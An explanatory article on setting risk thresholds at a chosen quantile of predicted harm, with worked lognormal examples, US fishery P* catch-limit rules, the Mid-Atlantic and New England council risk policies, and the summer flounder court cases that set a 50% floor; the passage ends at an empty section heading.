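# Setting risk thresholds at a chosen quantile of predicted harm

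## What it means to set a threshold at a quantile

A quantile threshold is a rule for deciding how much of a risky activity to allow when its harm is uncertain. A decision-maker sets a limit on harm and the largest chance of exceeding it that they will accept. Analysts predict the harm as a distribution, which is a range of possible values with their probabilities. The activity may then go ahead at any size for which the predicted chance of exceeding the limit is no greater than the accepted chance. Several US fishery councils set catch limits this way, and environmental regulators use percentiles of predicted harm in related rules. Anyone deciding whether to release or enlarge an AI system whose harms they can estimate only poorly faces the same problem.

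A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. Percentiles are quantiles expressed in hundredths, so the 95th percentile is the 0.95 quantile.

### Two forms of one condition

The rule needs an action whose size someone can adjust, such as the tonnes of fish a fleet lands or the number of people who get access to a product. The action's harm is H. Nobody knows H in advance, but analysts can give it a predictive distribution: the probabilities they assign to its possible values, given what they know now. The limit L is the level of harm that H should not pass, and the risk tolerance p is the largest acceptable probability that it does. The rule then reads:

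P(H > L) ≤ p

The second form requires the (1 − p) quantile of H to be no larger than L. If the tolerance p is 0.05, the 95th percentile of harm must be no larger than the limit.

The chance that H exceeds L is at most p exactly when the (1 − p) quantile of H is at most L, whatever the shape of the distribution. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, define the (1 − p) quantile as the smallest value t for which P(H ≤ t) is at least 1 − p. If the chance that H exceeds L is at most p, then P(H ≤ L) is at least 1 − p, so L is one of the values that qualify as t, and the quantile is at most L. Conversely, if the quantile is at most L, then at least 1 − p of the probability lies at or below the quantile and therefore at or below L, so the chance that H exceeds L is at most p.

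It helps to state the threshold both as a probability and as a quantile. A minister or a fishery council can argue about "one chance in twenty" without knowing any statistics. The quantile is in the same units as the limit, so it also shows how far inside or outside the limit a proposal falls. When low values are the harmful ones, as with the number of fish left in the sea, the rule is reversed and the 5th percentile must stay above a floor.

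### A worked example

Suppose H follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Lognormal distributions have a long right tail and arise when an outcome is the product of many uncertain factors. Suppose also that H has a median of 10, in any unit, and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8. Any quantile of H is then 10 × exp(0.8z), where z is the matching quantile of the standard bell curve (1.28 for the 90th percentile, 1.64 for the 95th). The mean is about 13.8.

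With a limit of 30, the same action can pass or fail on the same evidence, depending only on the tolerance. At a 10% tolerance it passes, because the 90th percentile of predicted harm is about 27.9. At a 5% tolerance it fails, because the 95th percentile is about 37.3. The chance of exceeding the limit is about 8.5%, which lies between the two tolerances.

Failing need not mean a ban, since the action can shrink. If harm grows in proportion to size, the largest permitted size is the limit divided by the chosen quantile:

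| Tolerance | Quantile of harm | Permitted size, as a multiple of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6 | 1.53 |
| 10% | 27.9 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 37.3 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 64.3 | 0.47 |

Better information also changes the permitted size. If research halves the log standard deviation to 0.4 and leaves the median at 10, the 95th percentile drops to 19.3, and at a 5% tolerance the permitted size almost doubles, from 0.80 to 1.55 times the proposal. Because this rule permits less activity when uncertainty is greater, whoever wants to fish or build more has a reason to pay for the research.

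### A percentile of what?

The spread of 0.8 in the example could represent variability, meaning real differences between people, or uncertainty about a harm that everyone shares. If it is variability, about 5% of people will suffer harm above 37.3, and further study will not change that. If it is uncertainty, there is a 5% chance that everyone will suffer harm above 37.3, and more data could change that figure.

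The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes variability from uncertainty in its 2001 guidance on assessing risks at contaminated sites. Risk varies among people who drink from the same contaminated source because they drink different amounts, weigh more or less and differ in genetic resistance. Assessors are uncertain when they lack knowledge, such as how much water intake varies in the population. The agency uses the 90th to 99.9th percentiles of risk across people to find a "reasonable maximum exposure", which describes someone highly exposed.

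Most real cases contain both. Suppose people differ with a log standard deviation of 0.64, and analysts are unsure of the median with a log standard deviation of 0.48. The two combine to 0.8 (the squares add), so the pooled distribution is exactly the one above. Yet there are now at least four figures that someone could loosely call the 95th percentile:

| Reading | Harm | Against a limit of 30 |
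|---|---|---|
| Median person, 95th percentile of the uncertainty | 22.0 | passes |
| 95th-percentile person, central estimate | 28.7 | passes |
| 95th percentile of the pooled distribution | 37.3 | fails |
| 95th-percentile person, 95th percentile of the uncertainty | 63.1 | fails |

A rule that names a percentile without saying what varies along it is incomplete. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, ask for three separate choices: how large an effect on an individual counts, what share of the population may suffer an effect that large, and how confident the assessor must be. For example, an assessor might look for the dose at which only 1% of people lose more than a tenth of their body weight, and then take a cautious estimate of that dose. This caution matters because the 90% interval for the target dose spanned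 a factor of 40 to 60 in Chiu and Slob's two example datasets. The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* on low-dose risk records that participants wanted a similar statement, with blanks for the level of risk, the percentile individual and the confidence.

"Confidence" has a stricter meaning in statistics, where a confidence level is easily confused with a percentile of harm. An upper confidence bound is computed from data by a method whose results exceed the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. EPA guidance, for example, covers the 95% upper confidence limit on a contaminant's mean concentration. If 25 soil samples have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, that limit is about 11.4, while the 95th percentile of the concentrations themselves is about 16.6 if they are normally distributed. With 400 samples, the limit falls to about 10.3 and the percentile barely changes.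 The limit accounts for sampling error in the mean, but it doesn't protect people who live on the most contaminated soil. Chiu and Slob use "confidence" more loosely to mean a percentile of an uncertainty distribution, which is a probability about the unknown dose itself.

### Safety factors, worst cases and means

Toxicologists often set an exposure limit by taking the highest dose that produced no adverse effect in a long-term animal study and dividing it by a safety factor of 100. Chiu and Slob object that the risk remaining at this limit is unknown and may differ from one chemical to another, and that above the limit an assessor can say only that harm "cannot be excluded". In the lognormal example, suppose the rule is that three times the median harm must not exceed 30. An action with a median of 10 just meets this rule, whatever its spread, but its chance of exceeding 30 is 0.3% if the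 log standard deviation is 0.4, 8.5% if it is 0.8 and 18% if it is 1.2. A quantile threshold would instead give every action that just meets it the same chance of exceeding 30, and the margin between the median and the limit would vary with the spread.

A worst-case rule requires harm to stay within the limit for every possible value of the unknown quantities. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe a limit on probability as a compromise with this requirement, which can be too costly or even impossible to meet. A lognormal harm has no maximum, so a worst-case rule would forbid the example action at any size. The rule becomes usable if the analyst puts a ceiling on the distribution, but the decision then depends on where the ceiling is. Worst-case reasoning does have the advantage of not needing probabilities. Guidelines from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in the National Academies'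 *Excerpts from the Food and Agriculture Organization Report Precautionary Approach to Fisheries*, suggest it where there are too few observations to assign any. A manager can then pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

A mean-based rule compares expected harm with the limit. In the example, expected harm is 13.8, well below the limit of 30, and the action could grow to 2.2 times its proposed size before the mean reached the limit. At that size, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about one in three. Whether that chance is too high depends on how serious an error in each direction would be.

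Using a mean can also build in caution. *The Evolution of Precautionary Approaches to Fisheries Management* (Thompson and Mace, 1997) describes a rule that the North Pacific fishery council adopted in 1996 for its best-studied groundfish. Scientists estimate a distribution for the fishing rate that would yield the largest sustainable catch. The arithmetic mean of that distribution is the absolute limit, and the harmonic mean, which is always lower, is the ceiling on the target. The gap between them widens with uncertainty. The ceiling is 86% of the limit when the standard deviation is 40% of the arithmetic mean, and 50% when the standard deviation equals the arithmetic mean. The council doesn't have to state an acceptable probability, which is convenient but leaves the level of risk it accepts unstated.

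### Who supplies which number

Much of the rule's appeal is that it separates a judgement about values, the tolerance, from a judgement about facts, the distribution. In "Using Simulation Models to Investigate the Impacts of P*-Based Control Rules", Susko and Berkson make this division for US fisheries, with scientists describing the uncertainty in their estimates and managers deciding the acceptable level of risk. The division makes sense because biologists have no special standing to decide what chance of a depleted stock a fishing town should live with, and council members usually have no special skill in estimating the stock.

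The separation predates its use in fisheries. As EPA recounts, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1983 that regulatory agencies should keep a conceptual distinction between assessing risks and managing them. Managers can put this into practice by setting a risk tolerance before the assessment arrives, which makes it harder for anyone to choose the number afterwards to get the catch or permit they wanted. When new data come in, scientists can revise the distribution without reopening the argument about how much risk to accept.

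This works only if the managers supply a number. Thompson and Mace quote the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that straddle national waters, which requires the risk of exceeding limits to be "very low" but gives no figure. According to the FAO guidelines, when managers leave such things open, the analysts have to assume targets and decision rules themselves, and should calculate how much uncertainty their assumptions add. This returns the value judgement to the scientists. FAO also asks for a formal institution in which the parties agree on targets and limits, with a clear path from advice to decision.

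A manager who picks a risk tolerance may not know how much protection it gives. Susko and Berkson warn that the same tolerance does not protect all species equally. Atlantic menhaden can withstand an occasional year of overfishing, while sandbar sharks are slow to recover from one, so a 30% chance of overfishing is much more serious for the shark. Scientists therefore also need to show managers what each tolerance would do, and the two groups need to consult each other rather than strictly divide the work.

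### From industrial planning to fisheries

The mathematics comes from operations research, the study of planning problems in industry and government. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) proposed a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. Their later paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), states the central idea that a plan may violate its constraints, up to specified probabilities. It also shows that, under certain conditions, a planner can convert such a problem into one with no random quantities.

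Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, sets out how the conversion works. If the distribution has a known form and its mean and variance determine it, the constraint on probability becomes

mean + K × standard deviation ≤ limit

where K depends on the tolerance. For a bell curve and a tolerance of 5%, K is 1.64. If the form of the distribution is unknown, Hillier falls back on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance, and K rises to 4.36. He cautions that this will usually overstate the margin greatly. In the lognormal example it would put the figure to compare with the limit at about 71, when the true 95th percentile is 37.3. So not knowing the shape of the distribution can cost as much activity as a much stricter tolerance would.

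Fisheries managers had usually treated the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield as a target, and fleets often overshot it. The 1995 UN agreement made that rate a limit. Managers then needed a way to decide how far below the limit to aim, and John Caddy and McGarvey proposed one in 1996. Managers choose the limit and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and scientists estimate the uncertainty in the current fishing rate. The target is the rate at which the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit equals the chosen probability.

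FAO's annex *Using an LRP to Set a Risk-Averse Target for Exploitation* applies the same method to a limit reference point (LRP) of 0.6. Its figures fit the formula target = 0.6 / (1 + zσ), which assumes normally distributed errors. Here σ is the standard deviation as a fraction of the target, and z is the standard normal value exceeded with a probability equal to the tolerance. With σ at 0.5, a 30% tolerance gives a target of 0.475 and a 10% tolerance gives 0.365. With σ at 1.0, the target for a 10% tolerance falls to 0.26, less than half the limit.

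Caddy and McGarvey also tried lognormal errors. Normal and lognormal errors gave similar targets for tolerances between 10% and 30%, but the targets diverged at 5%. The gap keeps growing at stricter tolerances. With σ at 0.5 and a tolerance of 1%, the normal distribution gives a target of about 0.28, and a lognormal with the same mean and spread gives about 0.22. For strict tolerances, the target therefore depends on both the managers' choice of probability and the scientists' choice of distribution, which the data may hardly constrain.

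The 1996 method assumed that the limit was known exactly, which is never true in a fishery. Caddy and other colleagues later removed that assumption. The rule keeps its form but compares the ratio of harm to limit with 1, and uncertainty about the limit leaves less of the tolerance for uncertainty about harm. If the limit of 30 in the lognormal example is only a median estimate, with an independent log standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of exceeding it rises from 8.5% to about 11%, and the action now fails at a 10% tolerance. Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, added uncertainty about how well managers would carry out their decisions, in a method they devised specifically to satisfy a US statute.

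## How a US fishery turns a risk tolerance into a catch limit

That statute is the Magnuson-Stevens Act, which governs fishing in US federal waters and which Congress reauthorized in 2006. Eight regional councils write management plans for their fisheries and submit them to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the National Marine Fisheries Service. Before 2006 a council could try to prevent overfishing by restricting trips, days at sea or the size of fish that boats kept. The reauthorized act requires every plan to include a way of setting annual catch limits "at a level such that overfishing does not occur in the fishery". Any fishing arguably carries some risk of overfishing, as Shertzer and colleagues point out, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

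### Three catch figures

The limit on a year's fishing comes out of three figures, each with its own author.

| Figure | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | The catch from fishing the stock for a year at the highest permitted rate | Assessment scientists estimate it |
| Acceptable biological catch | A ceiling at or below the overfishing limit, to allow for scientific uncertainty | The council's scientific committee recommends it |
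| Annual catch limit | The most that the fishery may take in the year | The council sets it, at or below the acceptable biological catch |

The act itself bars a council from setting a catch limit above its scientists' recommendation. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015), which covers the coast from New York to North Carolina, describes how scientific uncertainty came to be included in that recommendation. Before 2006, councils commonly used control rules, which are formulas fixed in advance that turn an assessment into a permitted catch, but those rules seldom allowed for scientific uncertainty. In 2009 the Service issued guidelines that added this allowance and formally divided the work between scientists and managers. Scientists determine how uncertain the overfishing limit is, and the council must tell them the acceptable probability of overfishing before they recommend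 a catch.

A council that states its risk tolerance therefore gives up the freedom to simply vote for a higher catch if the result disappoints fishermen. It can change its general policy or wait for a new assessment.

### From a probability to tonnes

Fishery scientists call the acceptable probability of overfishing P* (P-star). Overfishing happens when the catch is larger than the true overfishing limit, which is unknown. The chance of overfishing at a given catch is therefore the chance that the true limit is below that catch. To keep this chance at P*, the scientists set the catch at the P* quantile of their distribution for the overfishing limit. They use a low quantile because the danger is that the true limit is low.

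If the distribution is lognormal, the calculation takes one line:

acceptable biological catch = median overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the limit's logarithm, taken from the assessment or a default, and z is the standard normal quantile at P*. For any P* below 0.5, z is negative and the catch is below the median limit. If the median overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes, σ is 0.36 and P* is 0.40, then z is −0.253, zσ is −0.091, and the catch is 91.3% of the limit, or about 9,130 tonnes.

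| P* | z | Catch if σ = 0.36 | Catch if σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.025 | 9,910 t | 9,790 t |
| 0.45 | −0.126 | 9,560 t | 9,010 t |
| 0.40 | −0.253 | 9,130 t | 8,100 t |
| 0.25 | −0.674 | 7,840 t | 5,700 t |
| 0.10 | −1.282 | 6,300 t | 3,440 t |

The second σ corresponds to a standard deviation equal to the mean. The Mid-Atlantic scientists use this value by default when an assessment has no credible estimate of the spread.

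The table also shows that uncertainty has little effect on the catch limit when P* is close to one half. Research that halved σ from 0.83 would raise the permitted catch by about 32% at a P* of 0.25, but by only about 1% at 0.49. A council with a tolerance that high still formally uses a quantile rule, but its catch limit barely depends on how well the stock is understood, so the fleet gains almost nothing from paying for a better survey.

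Using the mean in the formula instead of the median is an easy mistake. When σ is 0.83, the mean of a lognormal distribution is 41% above its median. A scientist who made this mistake at a P* of 0.40 would recommend about 11,450 tonnes, and the actual chance of overfishing would be about 56% instead of the intended 40%.

An inaccurate distribution causes a similar problem. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's scientists acknowledge that P* is then no longer the probability of overfishing but "simply" an ad hoc way of leaving a buffer. They therefore sort stocks by how much they trust the assessment. For the best assessments, they take the distribution from the statistical model. For others, they accept one that the assessors have widened by expert judgement, or they substitute their own. Where they have no reliable estimate of the overfishing limit, they do not use P* and instead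 set the catch case by case.

### Setting catches for several years ahead

The one-line formula starts from a finished distribution for a single year. Shertzer and colleagues worked out in 2008 how to get from an assessment to a series of annual catches. The difficulty is that managers control the catch in tonnes, but overfishing is defined by the fishing mortality rate, written F, which measures how fast fishing removes fish from the stock. (An F of 0.2, acting alone, would remove about 18% of the fish in a year.) The same tonnage means a low F in a large stock and a high F in a small one, and the stock changes every year. Their method simulates the stock forward:

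1. The analyst creates many copies of the stock, each with different numbers of fish at each age. The spread among the copies represents uncertainty about what is in the sea now.
2. The analyst picks a trial catch target for the year and draws an actual catch for each copy from a distribution centred on that target, since fleets seldom land exactly what managers intend.
3. For each copy, the analyst calculates the F that would produce its catch. Together these values form a predictive distribution for the year's F.
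4. The analyst computes the probability that F exceeds the limit rate, which is itself uncertain.
5. If that probability differs from P*, the analyst adjusts the trial target until the two match. The result is the year's catch target.
6. Each copy then moves forward a year: young fish join it, some fish die naturally, and the fleet takes its catch.
7. The analyst repeats steps 2 to 6 for each later year, until catches based on the next assessment can take over.

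Step 4 uses a weighted average:

P(F > F_lim) = ∫ P(F > θ) f(θ) dθ

where θ runs over the possible values of the limit rate and f(θ) is the probability density of each. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limit is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, and that F exceeds these values in 20% and 2% of the copies. The probability of overfishing is then 11%. The formula assumes that errors in F and in its limit are unrelated. Shertzer and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated assessments and found a correlation of −0.004, although they also give a more general formula for stocks where the two are linked.

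Their example is gag, a grouper caught off the southeastern United States. A 2006 assessment, using data through 2004, had estimated the stock's biomass at nearly 90% of the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. They simulated 10,000 copies of the stock for ten years each. Landings stayed at their recent average for the first three years, 2005 to 2007, and the method set the catch from 2008. They built the distribution for the limit rate from the relation between spawning fish and young fish, drawing on what biologists knew about similar species. The assessment reported only single estimates for the numbers of fish at each age, so even the method's inventors had to assume a spread, which they took from the year-to-year variation in young fish.

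In the first three years, overfishing occurred in at least half of the projections. With P* at 0.1, the method cut the fishing rate in 2008 to a level at which only a tenth of the projections involved overfishing. The spawning stock then grew, and so did the permitted catch. Shertzer and colleagues tried values of P* from 0.05 to 0.30. Higher values allowed larger catches, but the difference shrank over the years because smaller early catches let the stock recover faster. Tighter control of the fleet, which kept actual catches closer to the target, also allowed a larger target at the same risk.

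P* is the chance of overfishing in a single year. If years are independent, the chance of overfishing at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − P*)^T. Over five years, that is 41% for a P* of 0.10, 83% for 0.30 and 95% for 0.45. Years that depend on the same assessment are not independent, though. If the assessment overstates the stock, every catch based on it will be too high. This dependence makes the chance of at least one year of overfishing lower than the formula gives, but it also means overfishing tends to happen several years in a row, which is worse for a species that recovers slowly.

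Under the federal scheme, managers can account for the method's two kinds of uncertainty separately. The acceptable biological catch allows for scientific uncertainty, and a council can add a lower catch target in case the fleet catches more than intended. Shertzer and colleagues don't recommend the method for every stock. Where data are poor, they expect managers to need expert judgement or to manage groups of species together, and a depleted stock needs a recovery plan.

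### The Mid-Atlantic council's sliding tolerance

A council could choose one P* and apply it to everything. The Mid-Atlantic council instead lowers its tolerance as a stock shrinks, and its schedule has the force of federal regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council risk policy* (50 CFR 648.21) ties P* to the ratio of a stock's biomass to its target, which is the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Calling this ratio b, the schedule is:

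- P* = 0 if b is 0.1 or less
- P* = 0.5 × (b − 0.1) if b is between 0.1 and 1
- P* = 0.45 + 0.08 × (b − 1) if b is between 1 and 1.5
- P* = 0.49 if b is 1.5 or more

A stock at 0.7 of its target gets 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

The overfishing limit also falls when there are fewer fish, so the catch shrinks twice over. Suppose the limit is proportional to biomass and stands at 10,000 tonnes when the stock is at its target, with σ at the default of 0.83:

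| Biomass / target | Overfishing limit | P* | Acceptable biological catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15,000 t | 0.49 | 14,690 t |
| 1.0 | 10,000 t | 0.45 | 9,010 t |
| 0.7 | 7,000 t | 0.30 | 4,520 t |
| 0.5 | 5,000 t | 0.20 | 2,480 t |

When the stock is 30% below its target, the catch limit is half what it would be at the target. If P* stayed at 45%, the limit would be about 6,300 tonnes, so the smaller stock accounts for about 60% of the drop and the lower P* for the other 40%.

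When a stock falls below half the target, the Service declares it overfished and the council has to adopt a rebuilding plan. The catch must then have at least a 50% chance of keeping fishing below the rate that would rebuild the stock on time. If the ordinary schedule gives a lower catch than the rebuilding plan, the scientists must recommend the lower one. But the Code of Federal Regulations lets them use the higher, rebuilding-based catch for Atlantic mackerel and bluefish, even though the schedule was designed to protect stocks in trouble.

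Scientists cannot calculate a P* quantile for a stock with no estimate of the overfishing limit. Until they have an estimate, the regulation lets fishing continue but freezes the acceptable catch. They may recommend an increase only if the stock is stable or growing (and above its target, where one exists), and if they explain their method and certify that overfishing is unlikely.

### Why the council accepted more risk

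Under the council's stricter 2011 policy, P* rose to 40% at the target and stayed at 40% above it, with a cap of 35% for species whose life history made them especially vulnerable. A December 2020 rule replaced that policy with the present schedule. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Omnibus Framework Adjustment to Modify the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's Risk Policy*, the purpose was to accept more risk for stocks at or above their targets, so that the council could set higher catch limits for healthy fisheries.

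Staff of the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council had set out the case a year earlier in the *Omnibus Acceptable Biological Catch and Risk Policy Framework Adjustment* (2019). The council had asked for a comparison of stock protection, yield and economic benefit, and staff recommended raising the cap to 45%. In simulations, this improved catches and other benefits to the fishery by 6% on average, and an economic model estimated the gain for summer flounder at $7.2 million a year. Staff also wanted to drop the separate, lower cap for vulnerable species, because assessments had become better at accounting for vulnerability directly and the scientists were applying that cap only to the ocean quahog.

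The council went further than this advice by letting P* rise to 49% for very large stocks. The options paper argued that a stock at 1.5 times its target is well above it, even allowing for error in the biomass estimate. At the time, only scup and black sea bass qualified.

Two of these claims need correcting. The change also affected stocks below their targets, because raising the cap steepens the slope below it. A stock at 0.7 of its target went from a P* of about 27% to one of 30%. Under the option staff preferred, the probability of overfishing scup reached 55% in simulations where the assessment persistently overestimated the stock, against 47% under the old policy. Staff were therefore wrong to write that this option never pushed the probability above 50% in any simulated scenario. The probability stayed within the 45% tolerance only if the assessments were not biased upwards.

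### How the courts set a floor

The cap is 49% because 50% is the legal maximum. Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council staff treat 50% as the highest P* the act allows, although the figure comes from a court. Two lawsuits over summer flounder, both from before the 2006 reauthorization, established how much assurance a catch limit must provide.

In the first case, fishing interests thought the 1994 commercial quota was too low. The government had assumed that fewer young fish would join the stock than had joined on average over the previous five years. A district court held that this assumption was not the best scientific information and substituted a higher quota based on the average. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Fishermen's Dock Coop., Inc. v. Brown* (1996), the government's quota had an 81% chance of meeting the fishing mortality rate in the management plan,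 and the district court's had a 59% chance. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals restored the government's quota. Everyone agreed that the regulations did not require certainty, so how much assurance to seek was a policy choice for the officials whom Congress had authorized to make it. The court did not hold that 59% would have been unlawful.

Environmental groups brought the second case, because they thought the 1999 quota too high. The plan required an F of no more than 0.24. Edwards (2000), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley*, writing for the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals, compared three proposals:

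| Who proposed it | Quota, million pounds | Chance of meeting the required F |
|---|---|---|
| Technical monitoring committee | 14.645 | 50% |
| National Marine Fisheries Service | 18.52 | at most 18% |
| Mid-Atlantic council | 20.20 | 3% |

The Service rejected the council's quota as too risky, rejected the committee's without any meaningful explanation, and adopted its own. Increasing the quota by about a quarter cut the chance of success from 50% to 18%.

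Government lawyers conceded that the Service needed a "fairly high level of confidence" that the quota would not lead to too much fishing. The court held that this meant at least a 50% chance. It relied on the act's command to prevent overfishing and on a regulation requiring measures that would "assure" the result, and it noted that the Service had used the same 50% standard in its plan for tuna, swordfish and sharks. This is a modest reading of "fairly high", but the court did not need a stricter standard to reject a quota with an 18% chance of success.

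The Service also argued that two other measures made up the difference, a larger minimum mesh size for nets and a recommendation that states reserve part of the quota for accidental catch. Edwards found no analysis of how much either would help. The recommendation was originally a requirement, and the Service had never estimated the effect of making it voluntary. The 18% figure already included some benefit from the recommendation, so the Service was counting that benefit twice. An agency that relies on safeguards outside the quantile calculation therefore has to estimate their effect.

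The government conceded that conservation takes priority under the act, and the court agreed that economic harm to fishing communities matters only when choosing between plans with similar conservation results. A council therefore can't justify a 60% chance of overfishing by pointing to the income it would bring.

The court in *Daley* applied Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The 50% floor still looks safe, because the Supreme Court kept earlier Chevron decisions in force as precedent and because the Service lost in 2000 even though the court was deferring to it. If the change affects the floor, it is more likely to raise it, since a plaintiff can now argue that the best reading of "prevent overfishing" requires more than an even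 chance of success. But the Fourth Circuit saw the level of assurance as a policy choice within officials' discretion, and *Loper Bright* leaves room for discretion that Congress has actually granted.

The federal guidelines have made the council's choice more prominent. In 2009 they defined the acceptable biological catch as accounting for scientific uncertainty. Under the current definition, which the New England Fishery Management Council (2026) reproduces in a draft of its policy, the catch must also reflect the council's risk policy. The guidelines also let a council phase in a change to the acceptable catch over up to three years, provided that overfishing is prevented in each year.

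### New England's search for a broader tolerance

The Mid-Atlantic schedule depends only on the size of the stock. The New England council wants its tolerance to depend on climate change and the condition of fishing communities as well. Its 2016 approach relied on simulating the consequences of management choices for each fishery, which the council abandoned as too slow and costly. A replacement took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the New England Fishery Management Council's *Risk Policy* (2026), and the council has been revising it since.

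The version it prepared for 2026 has five factors: the size of the spawning stock, recent numbers of young fish, vulnerability to climate change, the state of the commercial fishery, and the state of the recreational fishery. Technical teams score each stock on each factor from −4 to 4. Voting council members set each factor's weight, and the same weights apply to every stock. The draft policy recommends repeating the weighting every three years, at a meeting with few final decisions on the agenda, so that members are less likely to choose weights with a particular catch limit in mind.

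The scores and weights combine into a single number, which an S-shaped curve converts into a "probability of management success" between 0.5 and 1. For a catch limit, success means avoiding overfishing, so P* is one minus this probability. Because the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, changing one factor has little effect on the tolerance for a stock with a very high or very low score, but can change it substantially for a stock in between. The curve never goes below 0.5, so every combination of scores meets the minimum from *Daley*.

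Some of the factors can move the tolerance in only one direction. Climate vulnerability can only lower it, and economic stress in either fishery can only raise it. Peros and Brothers (2026), in *Risk Policy Report*, tested the method on 22 groundfish stocks with mock weights from council members. Cod in the western Gulf of Maine, with a depleted stock and few young fish, received a low tolerance, while haddock in the Gulf of Maine, with a stock well above its target, received a high one. They also found that the two fishery factors substantially affected the resulting catch rules.

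The mock weights show why. The commercial factor and the spawning stock each carried 23% of the total, and the recreational factor carried 13%. If the combined number is a weighted average, the greatest possible stress in both fisheries adds about 1.4 points, while the lowest possible score for the stock subtracts about 0.9. Severe hardship among fishers could therefore more than offset the effect of a badly depleted stock. Hardship is a reason to want a larger catch now, but it doesn't help the stock withstand overfishing. Letting it outweigh depletion is hard to reconcile with the priority for conservation that the D.C. Circuit found in the act, even though the result would stay within the 50% legal limit.

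It is also unsettled who will make the final decision on the tolerance. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Meeting Summary Risk Policy Working Group* (2026) lists five possible roles for the scientific committee, from only confirming that everyone followed the procedure to treating the result as one input to its advice. The group favoured the looser options, one of which would let the scientists change the probability of success, a number that the 2009 guidelines reserved for the council. One member, Gareth Lawson, argued that the scientists need discretion to consider kinds of scientific uncertainty that the policy does not capture. They could do that without changing the council's tolerance by widening the distribution for the overfishing limit.

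The tolerance still has to be converted into a catch limit, and New England has a different control rule for each of its management plans. Peros and Brothers describe three candidate rules for groundfish. One would set the catch at a continuously varying percentage of the overfishing limit, centred on 75%, and another would use fixed percentages for a few tiers of risk. Only the third would use P* and a distribution. Under a percentage rule, as under any fixed safety factor, the chance of overfishing would vary with how well scientists know the stock.

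The council scheduled final action on the policy for its meeting of 23–25 June 2026. The New England Fishery Management Council's *June 2026 Risk Policy Working Group Report* (2026) includes the results of the members' weighting exercise among the meeting materials. The work then moved to the control rules. The New England Fishery Management Council's August meeting papers (2026) list a University of Maine team's evaluation of rules that build in the new policy and an updated draft work plan for the groundfish rules.

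## Defining the harm and estimating its distribution

US law already defines the harm as overfishing, so the New England council only has to decide how much risk of it to accept. Councils assess overfishing for one stock and one year at a time. Anyone setting a quantile threshold in another field first has to define the harm and choose the unit and period for assessing it, since each choice changes how much a given percentage permits. They then have to estimate the distribution. When fisheries scientists have compared old assessments with later ones, they have usually found that the uncertainty stated in the old ones was too small.

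### What the percentage applies to

US fishery councils accept chances of overfishing close to 50%, while European managers accept a 5% chance of a different harm. Overfishing means that the fleet takes too much in a year. The European harm is that the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, drops below the limit biomass, the level under which it may produce too few young fish. A large stock can go through a year of overfishing without coming near that limit, so the percentages alone don't show which rule is more cautious.

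The period matters as much as the quantity. Any yearly tolerance compounds over time, as P* does, so a manager who cares about a longer period has to derive the yearly tolerance from the tolerance for that period. If the years are independent, keeping the chance of any breach at 10% over five years requires a yearly tolerance of about 2.1%, and keeping it at 5% over 20 years requires about 0.26%.

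Years are rarely independent, because a stock that is low this year will probably be low next year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the Northeast Atlantic, has measured how much this matters. ICES's *Report of the Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE)* (2013) gives simulated results for a stock with a 5% chance of being below its floor in any one year:

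| Correlation between successive years | At least one breach in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 33% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 16% | 26% |
| Nearly 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation makes a breach less likely but longer. Among the ten-year runs that had a breach, about a fifth had more than one bad year when there was no correlation, compared with about three fifths at a correlation of 0.9.

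A rule can also apply to each event separately or to all of them together. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) reports that in June 2010 the Pacific council, which manages West Coast fisheries, set 2011 catch limits for ten well-studied groundfish stocks at 96% of the overfishing limit. That level corresponded to a P* of 45%. If the fleets had caught the full amount and the uncertainty had been as stated, overfishing would have occurred in four or five of the ten stocks in an average year. If the errors were also independent, the chance of no overfishing in any of the ten was about 0.3%.

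The percentiles of separate harms generally can't be added to get the percentile of the total. Suppose ten actions each have the harm distribution in the lognormal example, with a 95th percentile of 37.3. If their harms are independent, the 95th percentile of the total is about 215, because ten bad outcomes seldom coincide. If one common cause drives all ten, it is 373, the sum of the ten percentiles. Setting a limit on total harm therefore requires an estimate of how strongly the harms are correlated, while setting a limit on each event does not.

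### Three readings of a 5% rule

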